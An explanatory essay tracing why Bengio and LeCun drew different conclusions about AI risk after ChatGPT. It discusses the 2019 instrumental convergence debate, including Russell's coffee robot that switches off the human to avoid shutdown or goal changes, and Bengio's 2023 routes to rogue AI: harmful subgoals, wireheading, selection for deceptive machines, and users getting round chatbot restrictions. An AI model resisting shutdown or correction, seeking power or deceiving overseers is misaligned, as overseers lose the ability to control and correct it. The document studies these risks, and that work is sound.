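# Why Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun drew different conclusions from ChatGPT

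## Who Bengio and LeCun are and what they were building before ChatGPT

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who, with Geoffrey Hinton, did much of the founding work on deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that can converse in writing on almost any subject. Over the following months Bengio cut his estimate of the time until machines match human abilities from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, and he began to warn of catastrophe. LeCun, who had much the same scientific background, continued to call such fears unfounded.

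LeCun, born in France in 1960, earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and in 1988 joined Bell Labs, then the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Bengio, born in France in 1964, moved to Canada with his family and finished his doctorate at McGill University in 1991. After a stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he went to Bell Labs and worked with LeCun. They later co-directed a Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains, and in 2013 they founded what became one of the field's main conferences.

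By late 2022 Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal, where he had taught since 1993, and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. *We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima* (University Affairs, 2024), a profile of Bengio, contrasts his largely academic career with those of Hinton and LeCun, who went to Google and Meta. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, and LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

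### The work behind the award

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Engineers show the network examples instead of writing rules for the task, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Deep learning uses networks with many layers between input and output. The Association for Computing Machinery recalled in its announcement of the award (ACM, 2019) that by the early 2000s the three men belonged to a small group still committed to this approach, and that other researchers were at first sceptical of their efforts to revive it.

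LeCun is best known for his work on convolutional networks, which detect the same small visual features anywhere in a picture. In the late 1980s he became the first to train one on handwritten digits. According to ACM, these networks are now an industry standard in computer vision, with uses from medical imaging to autonomous driving.

Bengio worked more on sequences and language. In 2000 he published a neural language model that represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, such as two days of the week. The model learned by predicting the next word, and a 2023 profile in TIME traces the foundations of today's language models to this work. LeCun, recalling their Bell Labs years in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, also said that Bengio "pioneered those models." Bengio's group later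 introduced a form of attention, which lets a network choose at each step which parts of its input to use. A program translating French into English can focus on the few French words that matter for the English word it is about to produce. Google researchers then built the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, out of many layers of attention.

ChatGPT therefore descends more directly from Bengio's research than from LeCun's. LeCun had spent at least ten years trying to get networks to predict what happens next in a video, hoping this would teach them how the physical world works. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun admits that he was not particularly interested in language processing and was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text.

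### What a large language model does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight in the network would have made the actual next token more probable. It adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process with another stretch. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and LeCun had advocated it for years.

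To write, the model runs the same forecast in a loop. It computes the probabilities, the software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the longer text goes back in as the next input. Output of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that the model produces one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. In symbols, the probability of a passage of *n* tokens is a product with one factor per token:

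p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model with only this training continues a text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further, first having experts write sample answers for it to imitate. People also rate many of its outputs, and more training then makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the badly rated ones less likely.

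Developers can also improve a model by scaling it, which means adding computing power and data without changing the basic design. In their 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton compared OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and found GPT-3's text noticeably better. They observed that two chatbots, Meena and BlenderBot, also kept improving as they grew.

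So the underlying technique was already familiar to both men when ChatGPT came out. But the public had not seen a general-purpose model that anyone could use without programming. A person could type a question, get a fluent reply, object to it and ask for a new version in the same conversation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did much better on problems that take several steps.

### What both thought was missing

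The same lecture contains the clearest statement of what Bengio and LeCun agreed on before ChatGPT. They wrote with Hinton that scaling would improve existing systems a lot, but that there were "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They pointed out that networks needed far more examples or trials than people do, and tended to perform worse outside the laboratory, in conditions unlike their training data. They also used a distinction popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman between system 1 thinking, which is fast and effortless, like recognising a face or following a simple sentence, and system 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and step-by-step. Deep learning had mostly succeeded at system 1 tasks, and they considered its use for system 2 tasks "still in its infancy".

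A text signed by three people can hide their differences, but what each man said separately is consistent with it. System 2 was Bengio's main research interest. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he dates his attempt to bring deliberate reasoning into deep learning back almost a decade, to the work on attention. Part of the aim was to have networks recombine what they had learned. Someone driving in a city with odd traffic rules, or just imagining driving on the moon, reuses pieces of knowledge in a new arrangement, and the 2021 lecture discusses how a network could do the same. Another part was to have networks learn about causes. A network that has only learned which things occur together may fail when somebody intervenes to change one of them, and Bengio's group had experimented with training networks on the effects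 of such interventions so that they would learn what causes what.

He also cared about whether a system can estimate its own uncertainty. Ordinary training yields one model that fits the data. Other models may fit equally well yet give very different predictions for cases the data hardly cover, so a system that relies on a single model can make wrong predictions with high confidence. Bengio compares this to human experts committing too firmly to one view. He prefers that both machines and people keep considering every hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

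LeCun thought AI systems lacked a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict how a situation will develop or what an action will do. His usual example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of examples and simulated trials and still drive less reliably. The teenager already knows how objects behave, so he can foresee a skid and slow down even if he has never driven on snow. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), posted nine months before ChatGPT, asks whether human-level AI only requires more data and bigger models, and presents learned world models as LeCun's alternative. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published that June, LeCun (2022) proposed a complete architecture built around a world model.

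A world model predicts the state of the world that would follow from the current state and a possible action. A system that has one can simulate different sequences of actions and compare their outcomes before acting. A plain LLM instead emits one token after another without searching among possible outcomes. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that planning with a world model is what psychologists mean by system 2. He had approached this gap in LLMs through planning, and Bengio had approached much the same one through reasoning.

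Before ChatGPT, both men held that LLMs lacked something essential to human intelligence, and that more scaling would not supply it. That shared belief cannot by itself explain why they later came to different conclusions, but they could still disagree about how big the gap was. Bengio had been working for over two years on a new way of training large neural networks that he thought might bridge it. LeCun wanted a different kind of system, one that predicts abstract descriptions of the world and ignores details nobody could predict, such as every pixel of a video. Someone who thinks existing methods need an addition can reasonably expect progress sooner than someone who thinks they need to be replaced.

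### Evidence and updating

Both men saw ChatGPT, and only one of them changed his forecast. There is a standard way to describe such a case. An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, made in response to evidence, and Bayes's rule gives its correct size:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

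Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbours are back from holiday. She puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then she notices a light in their kitchen. She thinks a light at this hour has a probability of 90% if they are home and 30% if they are away, because they sometimes leave a lamp on a timer. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and her probability is now about 43%. Her husband believes the timer runs every evening, so he thinks the light is equally probable either way. His ratio is 1, and he has no reason to change his mind. Their daughter accepts her mother's ratio of 3, but she has had a postcard saying the neighbours will stay another week, so she started at 1 to 99. The light raises her probability to only about 3%.

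Two people can both reason well about ChatGPT and still come away with different forecasts. They may have started with different odds that human-level AI was near, or they may disagree about how surprising a fluent chatbot would be if human-level AI were still far off. Someone who thinks good conversation requires most of what makes up intelligence would find it very surprising, while someone who thinks text is unusually easy to predict would not.

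### Four questions

"Is AI dangerous?" bundles together several disagreements, and a person can change position on one without moving on the others.

Before ChatGPT, Bengio and LeCun do not seem to have been far apart on when human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive. Neither man doubts that it will. LeCun says so outright in LeCun and Manyika, though he dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence is itself specialised. Bengio thought in terms of decades to centuries, and the post by Meta AI treated training world models as a challenge for "the next decades". Both men also compared AI unfavourably with animals. In 2012 Bengio called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, adding that people should ask him again in ten years. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, LeCun still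 placed AI systems far behind a cat.

Whether LLMs lead to human-level AI is a separate question from how soon it arrives. Another method could reach it quickly even if LLMs never do, or LLMs could reach it only after a long time.

How dangerous a machine of that ability would be is a separate question from when it might be built. The danger depends partly on what people would use it for and partly on whether it would acquire instrumental goals, such as staying switched on because that helps it achieve whatever else it is pursuing. Bengio and LeCun had already disagreed publicly about instrumental goals in 2019. Bengio later said that before 2023 he thought existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, deserved some attention but would become relevant only in the distant future.

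The last question is what to do while all this remains uncertain. Two people may agree on every probability and still want opposite policies. Bengio illustrates this with two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

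## The 2019 exchange on whether capable machines would seek power

Bengio and LeCun argued about instrumental goals in September 2019, three years before ChatGPT, in the comments on one of LeCun's Facebook posts. LeCun had shared *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published in Scientific American on 26 September. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, objected to it, and Bengio joined in. A reader copied the thread to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, tidying the formatting and fixing some typos.

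### Dominance as a product of evolution

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which favoured instincts for survival and reproduction. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, and Zador and LeCun think this history leads people to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. But among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight, but over access to females, so Zador and LeCun connect dominance with testosterone more than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so, they argue, their intelligence "can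 serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun made the same case in the Munk Debate of 2023.

The essay does warn of other dangers. It predicts that armies will almost certainly turn AI into a weapon and that AI will disrupt much of the economy. It treats talk of a robot takeover as a distraction from these risks.

This is a good answer to the question of whether intelligence by itself produces a wish to rule, but it leaves open whether something other than evolution could produce the same behaviour. Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about power-seeking, finds a logical slip in the essay's subtitle in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. Even if evolution leads to a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that a system that never evolved will lack one. Turner thinks the essay's better point is that people choose the machine's objective. Anyone who fears a takeover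 therefore has to explain why that objective would lead a machine to seek power.

### Russell's coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds explained that survival and power help with almost any final goal, so a capable machine will tend to pursue both. A machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown, because it earns nothing while it is off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

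Russell reduced the argument to a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action changes the agent's situation with certain probabilities, and some outcomes bring a reward. Solving the problem means finding the behaviour with the highest expected reward. In Russell's version, the only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

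Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *q* be the probability that the human switches the agent off before the coffee arrives. The expected rewards are then:

leave the human alone: 1 − q

press the button: 1

Pressing is better whenever *q* is greater than zero, provided that it carries no penalty and causes no delay. The calculation has no term for hatred, a desire for power or an instinct to survive. Replacing the coffee with a cure for a disease would give the same inequality. Russell had made the same point in an earlier magazine interview, saying that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

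The argument therefore doesn't depend on the drive that Zador and LeCun say machines will lack. Their essay ends with a machine whose intelligence serves a goal that people have set, and the argument starts from that same machine.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun wrote that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards.

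He also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off. That is true of tasks that end, and giving machines only such tasks would be a sensible precaution. But it wouldn't protect someone who tried to turn the robot off before it delivered the coffee, and the task of Olds's stock trader has no end.

LeCun relied mainly on safeguards. He wrote that a car without brakes would kill people, but asked why anyone would build one. A safeguard works in the toy problem. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, the agent will press it only when *c* is smaller than *q*, the chance of a shutdown, so a penalty of 0.5 is ample when that chance is 1%. But the penalty covers only the button. If the agent can also lock the kitchen door, and nobody thought to penalise that, it can keep the human from the switch and still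 get the full reward of 1.

Zador suggested a similar case, in which an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Richard Mallah, another commenter, thought there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people had strong incentives to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

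LeCun did not expect designers to foresee everything, so he wanted a mechanism for adding new terms to a machine's objective whenever bad behaviour appeared, much as parents teach children and governments pass laws. He expected this to be much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Part of the objective would also have to be trainable, an idea close to his later proposal for objective-driven AI. He gave his employer, Facebook, as an example of correction. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the thread.

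Russell thought the example supported him because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that was not very smart but was connected to billions of people, and later had to replace it. LeCun thought this was unremarkable because people take measures when bad side effects emerge.

Facebook's engineers could make the change because their software couldn't stop them, but Russell was worried about machines that could resist such changes. If a robot's objective is to fetch coffee, it has the same reason to prevent its owner from changing that objective to tea as it has to prevent a shutdown, because either way no coffee will arrive. LeCun's mechanism works if the machine is too weak to interfere, or if designers have already found an objective under which it accepts correction, which nobody in the thread claimed to have done.

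LeCun also considered what people could do if the safeguards failed. In another copy of the thread, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he argued that heat, energy use and the speed of light limit how much computation fits into a given volume, so a smarter machine would be larger, need more power and be easier to attack. He added that a virus can kill a person despite having far less intelligence. People could also build a second machine solely to disable the first. He wrote that, given similar computing resources, the second machine would win every time because specialised machines always beat general ones. He offered no evidence for "always", and the second machine would have its own objective, so Russell's argument would apply to it too. These replies also address who would win a conflict rather than why one might arise,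 which is the subject of the coffee example.

In a further reply, LeCun wrote that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate. But a solitary animal like the orangutan would gain little by ruling others of its kind, so Russell's argument doesn't predict that it would try. The argument does predict that orangutans would avoid death, which they do, but they would do so anyway because evolution has given them that instinct.

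Zador also objected that killing people would seldom be a robot's best plan, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the problem as he defined it, and that changing the problem doesn't refute this. Russell was right, but his example proves only that such behaviour is possible, and Zador was asking how likely it is. Turner says that nobody in the thread recognised this as the real question. In his view, they should have specified the environment and the objectives a machine might have, and then debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine would learn to do it.

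Turner later warned that his own review had treated rewards as if they specified goals. A reward used in training shapes a network's inner workings, but the network does not necessarily end up pursuing it. LeCun had similarly written in 2019 that engineers trained the systems of the time in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carried out the task without regard to it. He knew of no good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, and until there was a hint of one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", an old expression for a pointless dispute. Russell answered that nobody needs to know how a future system would work to see the problem with giving it a fixed objective and making it ever better at achieving it.

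### What Bengio wrote

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Bengio often acts as moderator. In his first comment he asks LeCun to respond to Russell, and in a later one he summarises the arguments on each side. He then says he thinks everything depends on whether people can handle misalignment between a machine's objective and human values. He writes that it is "not clear we can for sure", but that it seems reasonable to think people will be able to in the future.

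Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take such an existential risk. The number was Bengio's own guess, as neither LeCun nor Zador had given one. If he was right, they and Russell disagreed partly about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of existential catastrophe is acceptable.

Bengio conceded a good deal to LeCun. He agreed that people have much more control over machines than over one another, because they can design and train a machine's objective. He hoped that machines that learned values would handle unforeseen cases better than machines that followed hard rules. He also wrote that he and LeCun were both trying to say that all this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media.

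But he did not accept that the problem was easy. He found it hard to deny completely that AI systems could one day be able to foil human attempts to set safe objectives, "although probably not in the near future". LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, and compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a technique Bengio had helped to invent. One network produces imitations of real data, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the other network keeps training, that network ends up producing a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts as real. He preferred Russell's approach, in which a machine estimates how uncertain it is about the consequences of its actions and avoids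 those that might hurt people.

Some of his worries did not require superintelligence. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. In his last comment, he responded to LeCun's confidence in correcting mistakes by arguing that a badly chosen law or objective did limited, local damage while people were weak. As companies, governments and perhaps AI systems become more powerful, he argued, they can exploit such flaws more easily and do more harm, which "does not leave much time and warning" to react.

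Another commenter asked whether people know enough about themselves to build a superintelligent machine that is friendly and free of faults. Bengio said no, but added that nobody knew building one to be impossible. He said such machines were "not for tomorrow" and that existing ideas might or might not lead to solutions.

### Bengio's reading of Russell

Bengio also read Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) before it came out. The book is about how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves, and Russell hoped it would persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. In an endorsement, Bengio called machines "that do what we ask but not what we really intend" a fundamental challenge for humanity.

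In his 2023 essay, Bengio recalls that the book made him more aware of existential risk. He understood the arguments intellectually but had not absorbed what they meant for his own career. He still believed AI research was on a good course overall and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before machines reached human level. He also thought such machines would probably work quite differently from current ones, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for them. LeCun reasoned in much the same way when he made his remark about the sex of angels. Bengio was glad some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own research.

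What Bengio said at the time agrees with this account. In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he said that AI was far from human level and that it was useless to guess when it would reach it, though he was sure this would not happen "in the next few years". He explained why with a metaphor borrowed from LeCun, in which researchers near the top of one hill begin to see other hills behind it but cannot tell how many there are.

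In 2019, neither man expected such machines soon, but they already differed about what would happen if someone built one. The risk by any given date depends on the probability that such a machine exists by then, multiplied by the probability that people would fail to control it. Bengio thought the first probability was very small for the near future and was unsure about the second, so evidence that the machines were coming sooner would be enough to alarm him, even without a new argument about their goals. LeCun trusted designers to keep the second probability low, so he could have cut decades from his forecast and still seen little reason to worry.

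## How ChatGPT shortened Bengio's forecast

Between December 2022 and the following spring, Bengio gradually saw evidence that such machines might come sooner. He recalls in his 2023 essay that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found unusual questions that it answered incoherently, which suggested to him that it was still far from system 2 reasoning.

One of Bengio's tests of ChatGPT was arithmetic. On the podcast Eye on AI in 2023, he said that it handled one-digit numbers very well but usually failed with three-digit ones, even when he told it to work step by step. Its replies stated that the calculation had been done but gave a wrong answer or a wrong explanation. He attributed the failure to weak reasoning, because a long sum uses the same few facts as a short one and only takes more steps.

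Over the next month or two, ChatGPT impressed him more and more. It still made things up and contradicted itself, but it usually at least appeared to reason, and he had not expected its command of language at all. His impression was that it was essentially passing the Turing test, in which a person chatting by text tries to tell a machine from a human. He said on The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers had expected that level of competence in perhaps 10 or 20 years. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing that July, he more cautiously credited such systems with mastering "at least surface-level language".

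Then OpenAI released GPT-4, and Bengio saw clear progress on system 2 abilities. He thought it likely that OpenAI had kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. OpenAI had not published the design, so this was a guess. If he was right, the progress was in tension with a post he had written in early 2023 with Hu, his doctoral student. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* called it unlikely that further scaling would make language models reliable. It cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Many of the tasks involved reasoning.

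A model can solve more problems than its predecessor and still fail unpredictably, so GPT-4's improvement was consistent with that post. But anyone who thinks reasoning requires a new principle should be surprised to see reasoning improve without one.

### Why the remaining distance looked short

Bengio shortened his forecast because he believed he knew what AI still lacked and roughly how to supply it. He did not conclude that scaling would be enough. He told the Senate that he and LeCun thought researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of reasoning, whereas Hinton thought they probably already had all the necessary ingredients.

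Bengio's diagnosis starts from the game of Go. The rules are short, so a world model of Go is small, but a program needs a very large network to choose good moves because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, with the rules as a constant check. An LLM uses one network both to hold knowledge and to work out what follows from it, so it has nothing separate to check its results against. Bengio thinks people keep knowledge and reasoning separate. He told Eye on AI that he had never driven off a cliff but had often imagined what would happen if he did.

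He therefore wanted one component, the world model, to represent knowledge and another, which he called an inference machine, to propose answers. To prove a theorem, for example, the inference machine proposes a sequence of steps, and the world model checks that each step is logical and uses only known facts. A proof with an invented step earns a poor reward, so the inference machine learns to be coherent. It can also practise on as many questions as computing power allows, not just on what people have written down.

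To train such a machine, his group had developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Standard reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, looks for the answer with the highest reward. A GFlowNet learns to produce each possible answer *x* with a probability proportional to its reward *R(x)*:

P(x) = R(x) / (the sum of R over all possible answers)

If one explanation of some data has a reward of 2 and its only rival has a reward of 1, a trained GFlowNet produces the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. A system that only maximised reward would always produce the first. Bengio hoped that keeping both explanations would stop machines from being confidently wrong.

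The results so far were modest compared with the hope. Bengio and Hu listed applications to drug discovery, scheduling computations and working out which variables in a dataset cause which others, none of which comes close to a general reasoner. Researchers also tend to think well of their own methods, so Bengio's sense that a breakthrough might be close deserves somewhat less weight.

But Bengio's forecast didn't depend on his own method succeeding. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, he points out that several groups were working on the known shortcomings and that ChatGPT's success had brought in billions of dollars. He also thought the missing part could use the existing kind of large network, trained with a different objective. If he was right, the gap might close in a few years with "minor algorithmic changes" rather than a new kind of machine.

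The sceptic in the dialogue brings up the hidden hills that Bengio mentioned in 2018 and asks why this time should be different. Bengio replies "Very true", then mentions the money, the recent surprises and the size of the risk. The money and the surprises are reasons to expect faster progress, but the size of the risk is a reason to prepare for early arrival without making it more likely.

### The numbers

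Bengio gave several versions of his forecast in 2023. The earliest with a date is in an article for Global News by Mannie (2023).

| Month in 2023 | Source | What would arrive | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mannie | AI that can reason through any task a human can | not given | a few years to a few decades |
| June | Bengio, FAQ | AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, 95% confidence |
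| July | Bengio, testimony | AI that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks | a few decades to a century | a few years to a couple of decades |
| August | Bengio, essay | human-level AI | decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, 90% confidence |
| September | TIME | AI that outperforms people at all tasks | not given | 5 to 20 years |

The earlier estimates are Bengio's recollections. In 2018 he said guessing was useless, so he had no precise forecast to revise, and the difference between a century and "centuries" probably means little.

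Bengio's range hardly changed between June and August, but he applied it to a different kind of AI. In June he was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive within the range, and by August he was 90% confident that human-level AI would. The chance he gave to a date outside the range had therefore doubled, from 5% to 10%. He may have used one range for both because he thought superhuman AI would quickly follow human-level AI.

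The midpoint of Bengio's forecast fell from roughly 45 years to 10, if we take the geometric mean of his earlier range of 20 to 100 years and of his later range of 5 to 20. The earlier midpoint is close to the figure he gave on The New Yorker Radio Hour, where he recalled that researchers had expected human-level AI in maybe 50 years.

The new range also looks too narrow given the doubts he expressed alongside it. In the FAQ he writes that superhuman AI could still be decades away, that he hopes it is, and that there may be a major obstacle nobody has seen yet. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should assign more than a 5% probability to outcomes outside the range of 5 to 20 years.

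Bengio also told the Senate that LeCun, like Hinton, now expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. If he reported LeCun's view correctly, he and LeCun still had similar timelines in mid-2023, and their disagreement about danger must have had another cause.

### From a shorter forecast to alarm

Bengio was at first more worried about people than about machines. His *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explains why he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which he says he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. He called it very dangerous and likely that people with bad intentions, or people who didn't understand the consequences, would misuse these tools and their successors. He thought risks should be weighed by their size and probability, and that distant risks were more uncertain. By that rule, a shorter forecast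 gives the risk of losing control of AI more weight, even if nothing else changes.

Bengio also adopted Hinton's argument that a machine with human-level learning would not stay at human level, because digital computers can absorb and share information much faster than people. Many copies of a network can study different material at the same time, then pool what they have learned by exchanging their weights. Bengio puts the rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need about 2,300 years to recite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 at 16 bits each, while a connection carrying 100 billion bits per second would transfer them in about half a minute. In his testimony, Bengio also estimated that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read the text ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months.

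The comparison of speeds somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because people who share a lot of background knowledge can convey a new idea in one sentence. Bengio also accepts that evolution has given brains ways of learning that current networks lack. ChatGPT already had most of these hardware advantages when it failed at three-digit sums. The hardware advantages multiply whatever learning ability a system has, so they make the step from human-level to superhuman AI look short but don't bring human-level AI any closer.

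People then discovered that a chatbot is easy to turn into an agent. In the spring of 2023, a program called Auto-GPT began running OpenAI's models in a loop. The user types a goal, and the program has the model break it into subgoals and choose actions, which can include actions on the internet. This requires no retraining. Somebody soon made Chaos-GPT and, as a joke, told it to destroy humanity. It was nowhere near capable of that, but Bengio worried about what the same method would do with the models of 5 or 10 years later. In 2019, LeCun had said that he knew of no good design for an autonomous machine, and Bengio had expected human-level machines to work quite differently from existing ones. Auto-GPT was crude, but it gave both men a concrete design to argue about.

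When Bengio read more of the research on AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable. In his testimony, he compares setting a machine's goal to writing a contract. No client can list every circumstance in advance, so a contractor can understand what the client meant and still deliver only what the contract requires. In 2019, LeCun had proposed correcting a machine's objective whenever the machine misbehaved. Bengio objects that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI they may get only a few chances.

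### How a machine might go rogue

In his May 2023 post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio sets out his argument in steps. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people because of its hardware. Engineers already train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does the same. If its goals did not reliably include human well-being, it could cause a catastrophe. Bengio stresses that this is a possibility, then describes several ways it might happen.

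In the simplest case, somebody causes the harm on purpose. Once the method is known and the equipment is cheap enough, one person driven by hatred, a cult or a psychotic episode could tell a machine to kill as many people as possible. Bengio notes that people had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months. This case doesn't assume that machines would seek power. LeCun's 2019 answer, that sensible designers would build in safeguards, doesn't help if the designer wants the harm or if someone else can remove the safeguards.

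A machine could also do harm as a step towards an innocent goal. If asked to fix climate change, it might treat people as the main obstacle and design a virus. A military system told to destroy an enemy's computer networks might start to treat the enemy's population as an obstacle. These are versions of Russell's coffee robot with higher stakes, and they also don't show how likely such plans are.

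Another possibility is wireheading. The word comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to send current into its brain's pleasure centres, and keeps pressing until it dies of hunger. A machine that learned to reward itself might stop pursuing the task it was meant to be rewarded for. It would then have a reason to prevent anyone from cutting the reward off, and that reason might far outweigh any rule its designers had added against harming people.

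The last route is competition. Companies and armies copy whichever systems perform best, and Bengio expects this to favour machines that are more autonomous and better at deceiving people. He is in effect answering Zador and LeCun's claim that AI has no drive to survive because it never went through natural selection, since a market can do some of the selecting. But customers also drop products that disobey them, so competition favours obedience too, at least when customers can see the disobedience, and so Bengio's worry applies best to machines that behave well only while someone is watching.

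One objection to this argument is that by the time anyone can build a rogue machine, everyone else will have powerful machines too. Bengio agrees in the FAQ that safe AI could help defend people. But researchers would first have to know how to make it safe, and he fears that one group could suddenly find an improvement that puts its system far ahead of all the others. He thinks society has a chance to adapt if progress is gradual, so the objection is much stronger if capability grows in small steps that many developers take at about the same time.

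### Why researchers might resist

The BBC reported in a headline on 31 May 2023 that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never used the word, and he wrote the August essay partly to explain what he had meant. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. A researcher who has spent decades on AI has to doubt both to accept that it might be catastrophic, and it is more comfortable to dismiss the thought or find a reassuring argument. Bengio says that he too had avoided the thought before 2023, and that he still sometimes wished he could push it away. He also writes about his grandson, then 20 months old, whose future he could no longer treat as abstract.

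Bengio's own case gives the account some support. The factors in it, his career, his reputation and his view of himself, should all have kept him from changing his mind. He changed it anyway, and people who reach an unwelcome conclusion usually have some evidence for it.

But feelings and interests can also lead a scientist to overestimate the danger. A scientist who says that his field could end humanity is also saying that it matters more than any other. Fear for a grandchild can make a danger seem more probable than it is, just as pride can make it seem less probable. And since 2025 Bengio has run LawZero, an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being serious. Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Running LawZero cannot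 explain why he changed his mind in 2023, but it could make it harder for him to return to his earlier view.

In 2023 Bengio's work on system 2 helped persuade him that human-level AI was close. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest safety risks. Both judgements may be right, but in each he gave a lot of weight to his own unfinished research.

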